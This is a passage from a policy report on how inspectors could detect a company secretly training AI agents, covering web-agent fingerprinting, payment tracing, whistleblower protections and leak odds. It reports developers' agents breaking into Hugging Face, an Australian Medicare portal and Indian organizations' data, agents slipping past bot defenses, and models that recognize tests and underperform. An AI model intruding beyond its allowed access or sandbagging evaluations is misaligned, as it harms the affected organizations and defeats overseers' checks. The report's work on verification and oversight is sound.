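An inspector with legal powers could do better by combining the two kinds of evidence. If OpenAI had kept the exchanges it believed Larkfield harvested, the inspector could use them to run a membership test on Larkfield's model. Distillation usually works by supervised fine-tuning, so the test should find a stronger trace than it would for RL, and distillation may therefore be easier to confirm. Developers may also cite distillation less often as an excuse for a model's surprising skills. Anthropic says early evidence suggests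 its new safeguards have cut the data harvested from its models by 90 to 99 percent. If other companies achieved the same, a surprising skill in a later model would be stronger evidence that its maker had trained the skill itself.

### When the test measures the wrong thing

An online service might not run the model it advertises. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the replies as Kimi's. Anthropic also says DeepSeek picked out requests that came through coding software such as Claude Code and sent some of them to Claude. If so, an inspector who tested DeepSeek's agent skills in the most natural way, by connecting a coding program to its service, might have measured Anthropic's model and accused DeepSeek of training an agent. To rule this out, the inspector needs to run a copy of the weights on computers the maker doesn't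 control.

The score also depends on how the model is tested. Before its extra training, the model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* solved 49.8 percent of the problems per attempt in OpenHands, but 64.2 percent if any of four attempts counted. The best model in *SWE-TRACE* went from 63.5 to 71.2 percent with a better search procedure at test time and no further training. These gains are similar in size to the ten points that RL added in *SWE-Universe*. The inspector therefore has to test the reference models with the same software, number of attempts and effort as the suspect. Even then, a poor scaffold may make a trained agent look like a tool.

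A model may also recognize a test and underperform in it, and Scher notes that evaluators lack methods that reliably withstand this.

The most serious limit is that a developer chooses what to release. Larkfield could copy its model before agent training begins, sell the copy as the declared tool and keep the agent for its own use. The product would then match the prediction. A state with a secret site would release nothing, and Scher accepts that the method can't work when development is entirely secret. It is best suited to catching a company that sells its agent-trained model as a tool. A company could plausibly be tempted to do this because customers will pay more for a model that finishes long tasks.

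Scher suggests giving inspectors early access to models before release. This would help with companies that have declared themselves, although inspectors would still see only the models they were shown. He warns that researchers can't yet predict well how a given amount of training will change a model's abilities, so an unexpectedly high score is only a reason to investigate. In Larkfield's case, the inspector could use the 23-point excess to justify asking for the training logs for the 2,950 chips' worth of "experiments and tests".

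## What traces do hidden agents leave on the internet and in payment systems?

If Larkfield sells only its tool and keeps the agent for its own staff, an inspector has no agent to buy and test. But much of an agent's useful work happens on other people's computers. An agent that books business trips has to open an airline's website, fill in a form and pay. The airline, the bank and the company that rents Larkfield its servers each keep a record of part of this. To use those records as evidence, the inspector has to show that the visitor was an agent and that Larkfield ran it.

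### Telling agents from people and simple bots

A website's owner can learn a lot about visitors before they click on anything. The internet address shows which network a visitor came from, such as a home broadband provider or a data center. The first message of an encrypted connection lists the encryption methods that the visitor's software supports, and the list differs between programs. The browser also reports its version and the device's screen size, fonts and number of processor cores.

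*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a website can identify a visitor from its internet address, encryption message and browser details. The researchers set up decoy websites, visited them with six agents, with simpler automation programs and by hand, and trained a classifier to name the visitor. It was right 60 percent of the time from the internet address alone, 45 percent from the encryption message and 93 percent from the browser details. With all three it reached 99.3 percent. The browser details included screen size, and ChatGPT Agent was the only visitor with a screen of 1,280 by 960 pixels. Agents running on the researchers' own computers were harder to identify from the network, because they shared an address and much of their software with a human user's browser.

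Attempts to disguise agents often made them easier to detect. One agent, Crawl4AI, reported an older browser version than the browser itself did, and the mismatch was a clue. Stopping an agent was harder than recognizing one. OpenClaw got past every defense that Fayolle and colleagues tested, including a puzzle that stopped most other agents, as did Claude for Chrome when running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model. The human data used for comparison were limited because they came only from the researchers' own two Linux computers.

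Websites can also detect agents by their behavior. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a website that recorded every action. The students moved the mouse in continuous curves, while every agent's pointer jumped straight to whatever it clicked. Some agents pasted their text, and those that typed left less than 10 milliseconds between keystrokes on average, far less than any student. A classifier using behavior alone had an F1 score of 0.999, where 1 is the maximum and both misses and false alarms lower the score. Using browser details alone, it scored 0.82. But on a task it had not trained on, it scored as low as 0.63 with behavior alone, while it stayed above 0.93 with both kinds of evidence.

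A site can also be built to bring out these differences. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, made a button that appears only when the pointer passes over a panel, because an agent that reads the page's code might find the button without moving the pointer. They also wrote a quiz whose hidden labels contradict the visible answers. Their classifier told six agents, human visitors and ordinary crawlers apart without error, although its F1 score was just above 0.6 after only three requests.

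### False alarms

Many existing detectors sort visitors into humans and bots, and agents fit neither group well. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, found that two such detectors misclassified 39.1 and 34.5 percent of agent sessions as human. Adding a third category for agents solved this problem. Even a detector that used only two measurements of mouse activity caught every agent, and 99.4 percent of the sessions it labeled as agents were correctly labeled.

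That test used equal numbers of humans, bots and agents, so the detector wrongly flagged roughly 0.3 percent of the visitors that were not agents. Suppose a travel site has a million visits a day, 10,000 of them by agents. The detector would flag all 10,000 and about 3,000 others. If a ban cut agent visits to 100 a day, the detector would flag those 100 and still about 3,000 others, so only one flag in 31 would be correct.

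Real sites would probably detect agents less reliably than the study did. The human sessions came from people solving puzzles, while the agents did ten ordinary web tasks, so part of the difference may come from the tasks. Choudhary and colleagues also conclude that they were detecting Playwright, the software the agents used to control the browser, and found no sign of reasoning in the signal. Replaying real human mouse movements did not hide the agents, but an agent that controlled its browser in some other way might not produce the same signal.

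### Agents that identify themselves

Some operators tell websites that an agent is visiting. In a scheme called Web Bot Auth, the operator publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the published key. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes this as a "passport for agents". Cloudflare, which about 23 percent of websites use for hosting or security, recognizes signed agents and keeps a register of known bots, according to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026). The scheme was still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, when *terms.txt* (2026) listed it in September.

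*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that they disclose by default that they are AI, and six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. Wang and colleagues tested seven agents against Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots, which fully blocked only Manus. Manus appears in Cloudflare's register, so it had probably identified itself.

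A government that allowed some agents could require them to sign their requests. Unsigned agents would then be a smaller and more suspicious group, although sites would still have to recognize them by other means. A violator could also sign its hidden agent's requests. *Proof-of-Agentness* points out that a simple script can use an authenticated agent's identity, so a signature proves who vouches for a request, not what sent it. Larkfield could let its hidden agent use the key of its declared search tool. But an airline that noticed this "search tool" completing forty-step bookings would have unusually good evidence, because the signature would identify Larkfield.

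### Which model is behind the visitor

An inspector would also want to know which model is driving an agent, because an unknown model would be more interesting than a commercial one. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) identified 14 models, all running in the same scaffold, from their clicks, scrolling and timing, with F1 scores of up to 0.96. A classifier trained on one scaffold did little better than chance on another, but training on both raised the score to between 0.74 and 0.81.

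The method is much weaker against an unreleased model. Lugoloobi and colleagues left each model out of the training in turn and measured how well the classifier could tell that the missing model's visits were unfamiliar. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored above 0.6 for most models and 0.84 at best. For one model it scored 0.38, which means that model's visits looked more familiar than those of models the classifier knew. A website's owner therefore couldn't count on noticing that Larkfield's agent was new.

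Decoy servers, which imitate real ones to attract intruders, can reveal more. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts on such servers over about three months and judged that eight might have come from AI agents. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoys that make the visitor write something, such as a note explaining a change, before it gets what it came for. The wording helps identify the model. Their system picked the right model out of 15 about 90 percent of the time and the right scaffold out of four 92 percent of the time. Models told to give a false name still wrote recognizably.

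Pasquini and colleagues say that this identifies what is attacking but not who is behind it. Decoys also attract only agents that go to places they have no legitimate reason to visit, so an agent that files expense claims would never visit one.

### Accounts, payments and rented servers

Identifying the operator usually means following records from one company to the next. The airline's log contains an internet address, and public registers show which company holds that address. If that company rents out servers, its billing records identify the customer, and the customer's bank has a record of who opened the account. An inspector would need cooperation or a legal order at most of these steps.

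| Who holds the record | What it shows | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Website where the agent has an account | Email address, phone number, activity | Who is really behind the account |
| Server-rental company | Payer, login addresses, amount of traffic | What the software was doing |
| Bank or card issuer | Account holder, merchant, amount, time | Whether a person or a program placed the order |
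| Cryptocurrency exchange | Customer's identity, where the coins went first | Who controls the later addresses |
| Agent payment scheme | The registered agent and its customer | Anything about unregistered agents |

Tracing an agent's visit back to its operator can fail at the first step. Fayolle and colleagues saw the cloud version of one agent, Browser Use, arrive from 35 different networks. A reputation service classed only 2 percent of its addresses as data centers, compared with 88 percent for ChatGPT Agent, because Browser Use routes its visits through home connections in the United States. An inspector who traced one of these visits would reach a household's connection and would then need the records of the company that routed the traffic.

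Opening accounts in bulk leaves a better trace, because the accounts tend to share addresses, phone numbers or cards. Anthropic used this kind of data in the distillation cases to tie thousands of accounts to a few laboratories. A covert program could avoid this by giving its agent a real employee's account, since the bank would have verified the employee's identity and would see nothing wrong.

Card payments are stronger evidence when the purchases make no sense for the buyer. For example, it would be suspicious if a software company with 200 employees booked and canceled 3,000 hotel rooms in a month. But the company might be testing a lawful booking tool that needs a person's approval at each step, and the card records would not be enough to tell.

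Anyone can see the amount, time and both addresses of a payment on a public blockchain such as Bitcoin's, but the ledger contains no names. Investigators usually get names from exchanges, which in many countries must check the identity of people who swap ordinary money for coins. Cryptocurrency can therefore make a pattern of small automatic payments easier to spot, although it can also be harder to find out who is making them.

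New payment schemes for agents could fill part of this gap. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in 2025, gives a registered agent a token that replaces the customer's card number. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also announced in 2025, the customer signs a digital mandate for what the agent may buy. Both schemes would leave a record that an agent had paid and on whose behalf. Coinbase's x402 scheme, by contrast, lets a program pay a website in cryptocurrency without opening an account there. Like signatures, the schemes that record identity would mostly document agents whose operators are not trying to hide them.

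### What the incidents of 2026 showed

In 2026, several developers' agents entered other organizations' systems during tests or research. Because the victims had not expected them, these cases are a rough natural experiment in whether outsiders notice an agent and can tell whose it is. The last column of the table is a judgment.

| Agent and place | Date of act | Noticed | Developer identified | How it came out | Could outsiders have named the developer unaided? |
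|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | By July 16 | July 20 | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | Possibly, with time and legal orders |
| OpenAI's agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | August | August; the government learned on September 10 | OpenAI reported it | Unlikely |
| Google's Gemini at three companies | May | By September | September | Google confirmed it | Unlikely |
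| Anthropic's models at three organizations | From April | By July 30 | July 30 | Anthropic disclosed it | Unlikely |
| Meta's model at one company | By August | By August | August | The Information reported it | Reporters did, probably from a source |
| Unnamed developers' agents at Indian organizations | No date given | By October 15 | Not publicly | Developers told the authorities | No |

The case of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, comes closest to a success. Hugging Face found the intrusion within days, although Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* dates the start to July 8, three days earlier than the table does. But Secure Blink, a security firm, notes that Hugging Face did not know who or what was responsible when it disclosed the intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned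 what was responsible after an internal investigation, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that it had already done so. The identification came from combining the two companies' records, which an inspector with access to both could do deliberately.

Hugging Face might have identified the source without OpenAI's help. It had outside forensic specialists, and OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The companies running those services would have had some record of who used them.

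In Australia, 84 days passed between an OpenAI agent's entry into a Medicare portal and OpenAI's report to the government. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that the agent reached non-public files but that no patient records turned up among them. In India, the national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced that agents from several AI developers had read organizations' business records, including personal data. None of those organizations had detected the access, according to Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* notes that CERT-In named neither the developers nor the victims.

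CERT-In's count of "none" overstates how often victims miss such intrusions, because it covers only cases that developers chose to report. An organization that noticed an intruder on its own might never appear among them. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations by September 26, and the share of them that had already noticed something would be the closest measure of the real detection rate.

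Outsiders are better at detecting agents used by criminals, probably because the damage is hard to miss. In September, the security firm GreyNoise reported a campaign that compromised at least 440 installations of print-management software in 48 countries, according to Eurasia Review. The same month, Spain's data protection agency was investigating its first reported breach by an AI agent (Townsend, 2026, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*). In December, the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent seeking its cloud credentials, while related attacks succeeded at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). In such cases, victims or investigators recognized that an agent was involved but still had to find out who was running it.

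Even OpenAI, which held all the logs, was slow to catch the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack. The behavior had emerged inside the company in May, CyberScoop reports, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Inspectors would need the power to choose which dates they examine. When two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later examined the incident, OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

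Covert programs are probably even harder to discover than this record suggests. These agents broke into systems, which security staff watch for, whereas an agent that books flights through a normal account does nothing to set off an alarm. In most of the cases, the developer also came forward, which a violator would not do.

### Lawful agents and programs that stay indoors

The other difficulty is that hidden agents would be mixed in with a large volume of lawful traffic. Wang and colleagues cite estimates that bots of all kinds produced 51 percent of web traffic in 2024 and that AI bots made 8.7 percent of requests for web pages in 2025. Many of those AI bots are crawlers that copy pages, so agents' share is smaller. But OpenAI, which makes Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, has about 50 million paying customers. If only one in a hundred of them sent out an agent on a given day, websites would receive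 half a million lawful agents from that company alone.

A ban would remove most, but not all, of that traffic. People who had already downloaded open-source programs like Browser Use and Skyvern could keep using them. An agent found on a shopping site after a ban would therefore more likely belong to someone looking for cheap concert tickets than to a developer training a new model. Repeated visits from one company's servers by an agent that matched no known scaffold and improved from month to month would be much stronger evidence of development.

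A careful program could avoid leaving these traces. Larkfield could train its agent entirely in copies of websites, then test it on the company's own calendars, code and expense claims. Airlines would have no record of the agent's visits, and banks would have no payments to search for. Only the employees who wrote the tasks and read the results would have witnessed the work.

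## Would insiders report a secret program?

An engineer who writes expense-claim tasks for Larkfield's hidden agent knows what the work is for, which an inspector mostly can't learn from chip counts, power bills, card records and website logs. The engineer could tell the inspector which of the 2,950 chips recorded as "experiments and tests" are training a model to file claims by itself, and where to find the tasks.

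### The duty to report

Arms-control thinkers use the term "societal verification" for relying on such people and on ordinary citizens. The physicist Leo Szilard proposed it for nuclear weapons in 1946, according to the workshop report *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023). In the late 1950s Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, two American legal thinkers, drafted rules that would require anyone who knew of a violation to report it immediately to a United Nations inspection service, and would bar nations from punishing them for it.

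The physicist Joseph Rotblat revived the idea after the Cold War in *Societal Verification* (1993). He argued that inspections that are 90 to 95 percent effective are good enough for ordinary weapons but not for a ban on nuclear weapons, because a state that hid a few bombs could blackmail the others. He wanted the treaty to require every member state to make reporting violations a legal right and a civic duty, so that telling an international agency about a secret program at home would no longer be treason. A hidden arsenal needs many specialists, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation.

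Rotblat's evidence that people would report a secret program was a 1958 poll in six democracies. In each country, at least half of those interviewed said they would report a secret attempt to make nuclear weapons. Scientists and engineers were more willing than everyone else (84 percent versus 69 percent), although they made up only about 1.5 percent of the sample. Saying this to a pollster carries no risk, so the share who would act is probably much lower.

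No treaty has tested the idea. Some participants in the negotiation of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons proposed a "Rotblat clause", but the states did not agree to it. The case for it is also weaker for AI agents, because Rotblat expected people to speak up out of fear of nuclear war, and an engineer may not be afraid of software that does routine work such as filing expenses.

### Mordechai Vanunu

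Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear center near Dimona until it laid him off in 1985. Before he left, he smuggled in a camera and took about 60 photographs. In September 1986 he flew to London and told his story to the Sunday Times. The paper had Frank Barnaby, a nuclear physicist who had worked on British weapons, question him at length before it printed anything.

American spy planes had already photographed the site in the late 1950s, and American intelligence concluded in 1974 that Israel had produced nuclear weapons. But American scientists who visited Dimona in the 1960s never found a plant for extracting plutonium, the explosive material in the bombs. Vanunu described one hidden on several floors beneath an ordinary-looking building, and his photographs showed its control panels and models of weapon parts. The Sunday Times used his production figures to estimate that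 Israel had 100 to 200 warheads, when many outsiders had assumed a couple of dozen. His description of the plant has held up better than that estimate, which was probably too high, since the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute puts today's arsenal at about 90.

By then almost thirty years had passed since construction began. Before the article appeared on October 5, Israeli agents lured Vanunu to Rome, drugged him and took him to Israel by sea. A court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for treason and espionage, and he spent more than eleven of them in solitary confinement. No inspectors visited the plant afterward. Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the plant did not violate it, and the government still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons.

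### Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek

The Soviet biological weapons program is a closer parallel to a hidden agent program, because the same fermenters can make vaccines or weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons. In 1973, two years before the convention took effect, the country set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organization, to continue the work in secret.

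Western governments had suspected a Soviet biological weapons program since 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused them of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention but couldn't prove it, and Western analysts did not know how large the program was or that Biopreparat was at its center.

In October 1989 Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to France. He told British intelligence that Biopreparat existed to make weapons, that it was far bigger than analysts had thought, and that its scientists had made plague bacteria resistant to antibiotics. The program had operated under civilian cover for 16 years.

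Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts denied everything, but David Kelly, a British member of the team, later wrote that technical staff at one site admitted to working on smallpox and that senior officials then contradicted them.

Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, who later called himself Ken Alibek, was one of the officials who received the visitors. He had believed that the Americans were running a similar program until a return visit to American sites in December 1991 convinced him otherwise. He moved to the United States in 1992. As a former senior official, he could describe the program's factories, built to produce anthrax by the hundreds of tonnes, and its plans to put smallpox on long-range missiles. His memoir, *Biohazard* (1999),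 puts Biopreparat's staff at more than 30,000. Other specialists dispute some of his claims, particularly about genetically engineered viruses.

Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the program in 1992 and ordered it to stop. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits tapered off within a few years, and Russia never opened its military laboratories. Two very senior witnesses had established the program's purpose beyond serious doubt, but inspectors still did not get access to all of it.

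Alibek's change of mind also suggests a way to encourage reports. Insiders who think the other side is cheating have a reason to stay loyal, so a government that wants those abroad to report violations should let them see that it is following the rule.

### How likely is a leak?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated how long a group of people can keep a secret. His model has three quantities: *N*, the number of people in on it; *t*, the number of years; and *p*, the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. For groups of a few hundred, his formula is very close to

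P = 1 − exp(−*pNt*)

where P is the probability that the secret has come out. The product *pNt* is the number of leaks to expect, and exp(−*pNt*) is the chance that there have been none.

To estimate *p*, Grimes took three secrets that insiders had exposed and assumed each had reached a 50 percent chance of exposure by the time it came out. For the American surveillance program PRISM, which involved 30,000 people over six years, *p* comes to 4.09 in a million. For the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left syphilis patients untreated, 6,700 people over 25 years gives 4.20 in a million. For a scandal over unsound forensic tests at the FBI, which involved about 500 people over six years, *p* is 245 in a million.

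The table applies the lowest and highest of these rates to a two-year covert program, along with the rate that would give a group of 500 people a 50% chance of a leak. The middle row uses the 287 people whom Baker and colleagues counted among GPT-4's named contributors.

| People who know | *p* = 4 in a million | *p* = 245 in a million | *p* = 700 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02% | 1% | 3% |
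| 287 | 0.2% | 13% | 33% |
| 500 | 0.4% | 22% | 50% |

With 500 people, the chance of a leak ranges from negligible to about one in five, depending on which scandal the program resembles. An even chance would require a leak rate almost three times the highest one Grimes found. Martin Robbins, commenting under the paper, objected that nobody can derive a general rate from three cases when one case's rate is over 50 times the others. His comment was part of a discussion that began with nmrqip's *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016). That flaw affected only the results for groups that shrink over time. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed it, and the results for groups of constant size, which the table uses, still stand.

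Grimes's lowest rates are probably too low for people who know the secret, because he deliberately overcounted them. For PRISM, he counted the National Security Agency's entire staff of 30,000. If only 1,000 of them knew about the program, the rate would be about 120 in a million.

Dimona and Biopreparat show the same effect. The Sunday Times reported that about 150 of Dimona's 2,700 employees could enter the hidden plant. If the plant had been running for twenty years, Grimes's method gives a leak rate of about 230 in a million per person per year. If Biopreparat averaged 15,000 staff over its first 16 years, the rate is about 3 in a million, but many of them had never been told what their work was for.

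The selection of cases has the opposite effect. All five secrets came out, and a secret that was never exposed can't appear in such a list. If there are many such secrets, the true rate is lower than any of these figures, perhaps by a lot. Grimes accepts that this bias is possible but thinks his other choices outweigh it. His 2021 paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, reused the lowest rate without adding cases, so the question remains open.

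The model also covers only whether somebody talks, not whether they talk to an outsider. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed flaws in the FBI's forensic tests, first wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors, who ignored them. An engineer at Larkfield might likewise complain internally for years without an inspector hearing of it.

### What protects AI staff now

Recent cases at AI companies would not reassure an engineer deciding whether to report a secret program. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026 it fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company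 said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody outside the company can prove whether such a firing is retaliation.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. A ban on agents would largely solve this problem, because building one in secret would be illegal. California, for example, already protects employees who report violations of the law to the authorities.

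Several newer schemes apply to AI in particular.

| Scheme | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act | Employees, contractors and suppliers' staff | Opened November 2025; legal protection due from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York attorney general's portal | Workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies | Announced September 2026 |
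| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Pending in Congress |

No authority seems to have published figures on how many AI workers have used these channels. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymized summaries of staff reports starting in 2027, which should provide the first figures.

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, but the law's whistleblower protection is narrow. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify and weakened the safeguards. An engineer who writes training tasks probably doesn't qualify, because assessing safety risks isn't part of the job.

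The federal bill would cover contractors, who write many of the tasks that developers buy. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect people who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to get it passed quickly in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November.

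New York's attorney general is asking for tips before the state's AI safety law takes effect. According to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*, the attorney general can already use laws on data security and hacking, and will gain explicit powers over large AI developers in January 2027. None of these laws bans AI agents, so a report that Larkfield was training one would not yet describe an offense.

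The EU's whistleblower rules leave national security to the member states and do not apply to classified information, so they would offer little protection to someone inside a government's secret program.

Independent groups help people who don't know whether they have anything to report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit, lets insiders ask outside experts questions without revealing confidential details. The National Whistleblower Center helps people find lawyers and is campaigning for the federal bill. Another nonprofit, Psst.org, stores workers' information in encrypted form and looks for others with similar concerns, so that nobody has to come forward alone.

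### Money and asylum

People who report a covert program may lose their careers, so several proposals would compensate them. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. If one engineer's report led a regulator to fine Larkfield $100 million, the engineer would receive $10 million to $30 million, or 12 to 35 years' pay at the top of the range Anthropic advertises for engineers who train agents. The money may take a long time to arrive, however, and the National Whistleblower Center is campaigning against delays in the SEC's program.

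Regulators can pay informants out of the fines they collect from companies, but they cannot easily fine a foreign government. In 1961, Szilard proposed that the accused government pay the informant $1 million, tax-free, and get it back if the information proved wrong. A state hiding a program would have little reason to pay, so the other members of a treaty would probably have to fund the rewards.

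Rotblat was wary of rewards because he thought they might encourage false reports and that people should act out of moral duty. Baker and colleagues would pay only after investigators had independently confirmed an allegation, which deals with most of his concern.

Employees of a covert program have also broken the law themselves, which gives them another reason to stay silent. Competition authorities face the same problem with price-fixing cartels, so they offer immunity to the first member that confesses. Immunity for the first employee to report a covert program might be a stronger incentive than money, since every employee would know that a colleague could report it first.

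Clark and Sohn wanted asylum for informants and their families, and Scher also mentions families. Informants need protection abroad, as Vanunu's abduction shows, and a state can also punish relatives who stay behind. Whatever their purpose, China's travel limits on the families of some AI executives would make a defection like Pasechnik's harder.

### Speaking up in a closed society

Rotblat conceded that most people expect citizens' reporting to fail under a dictatorship. He replied that a state that refused to sign the treaty would face sanctions, while one that signed would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory, where citizens could report. But a police state can watch who enters those offices.

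Baker and colleagues propose a way to protect informants. The state would have to send all the relevant employees to the inspectors' building from time to time, so that a visit would not mark anyone as an informant. Every visit would last the same amount of time, because a longer one might give an informant away. Inside, each employee could look at the employer's declarations on a supervised computer and privately say whether they were true.

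At Larkfield, this would mean showing the engineer the line "experiments and tests: 2,950 chips". The engineer would not need to steal a file or contact a journalist. To avoid detection, Larkfield would have to persuade every employee who could spot the lie to repeat it, or leave some of them off the list. If it left people off, colleagues who attended could mention who was missing.

The method depends on the state's cooperation and on inspectors knowing whom to invite. Neither condition holds for a program at a secret site whose staff are unknown to outsiders. The most likely witness to such a program is someone who gets out of the country, as Pasechnik did.

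### Hiding the purpose from the staff

An employer can also keep most employees from understanding what they are working on, but this is harder with agents than with weapons. A machinist may not know that a metal part is for a bomb, but someone who writes a fifty-step office task and checks whether the model finished it can see that the model is acting as an agent.

The employer's best defense against being reported is a cover story. Larkfield could tell its task writers that they were testing whether the model had become too autonomous. Only the people who saw that the results went back into training would know this was false. Contractors who didn't know the client's name would know even less.

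Inspectors could still piece together evidence from several employees. One may know that the company ordered 10,000 tasks, another that a team's model changes every week, and a third that the work is officially recorded as "testing". None of them could prove a violation alone, and the law may discourage them from reporting what they know. Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026) notes that British workers who go to a regulator must meet a higher standard of truth than those who complain internally. The government is asking whether this deters people from reporting.

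### False reports

Some informants are mistaken, and others want money, revenge or a visa. The Iraqi informant known as "Curveball" made up a story about mobile weapons laboratories that became part of the American case for war in 2003. Rotblat foresaw that a violator could also flood the inspectors with false reports to discredit the system. He proposed ignoring anonymous reports, checking each informant's good faith and punishing deliberate lies. Ignoring anonymous reports would be a mistake in a closed society, where few people would dare to sign their names. Scher wants anonymous channels, as do Baker and colleagues.

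As an invented example, suppose that inspectors watch 300 companies, three of which run covert programs, and that insiders report a program at 20 percent of the companies that have one and, wrongly, at 2 percent of the others. A report is then 10 times as likely at a company with a program as at one without (a likelihood ratio of 10). One report raises the probability that the company has a covert program from 1 percent to about 9 percent.

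A specific report is much more useful than a vague one because inspectors can check it. Anyone could say that a company is "up to something". But if an insider reports which folder holds the tasks and that the model trained on them last Tuesday, an inspector with access could find out in an afternoon whether that is true. This also limits the harm a liar can do, provided that inspectors check before anybody acts on the accusation.

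### When few people are left to talk

A covert program that automated most of its research might need only 20 people. According to the table, a team of that size has at most a 3 percent chance of a leak in two years, even at a leak rate well above any that Grimes found.

Baker and colleagues expect that a program would still need some people, such as managers and the staff who build and maintain data centers. But most of them would know about the chips without knowing their purpose. A technician who replaces faulty servers could report an undeclared building, but satellites or power records might reveal that anyway. An engineer who wrote the agents' expense-claim tasks would be a better witness, but a program would probably automate that job first.

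Baker and colleagues suggest a partial replacement, which is to require developers to train the AI systems that work as their engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could skip or undo that training, but a person would have to give the order, and that person would then know the secret too.

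## How well have intelligence agencies judged secret weapons programs?

An engineer who wants to expose a secret program may end up telling an intelligence agency, which has to decide whether the story is true. Agencies have made such judgments about nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and governments have released enough of their estimates for historians to check them against later discoveries. The IAEA finds undeclared sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies, and nothing seems able to replace those tips, according to Baker (2023) in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

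The dates below are approximate, especially for first suspicions, because governments release only part of what they knew.

| Program | Work began | First suspicion | Confident finding | Deciding signal | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | 1943 | By 1945 | September 1949 | Radioactive dust on an aircraft's filters | Expected the bomb almost four years too late |
| Iraq before 1991 | About 1982 | 1980s | July 1991 | A defector, then satellite images and inspectors' photographs | Missed the main method and most of the sites |
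| Iraq in 2002–03 | No active program | Carried over from the 1990s | 2004, that there was none | A search of the country after the invasion | Imagined a program |
| Iran's Natanz plant | About 2000 | By 2002 | February 2003 | Human sources and satellite images, then a visit | Missed much of the earlier buying |
| Iran's Fordow plant | As early as 2002 | About 2006 | Early 2009 | Several sources, mostly still secret | Found it years late |
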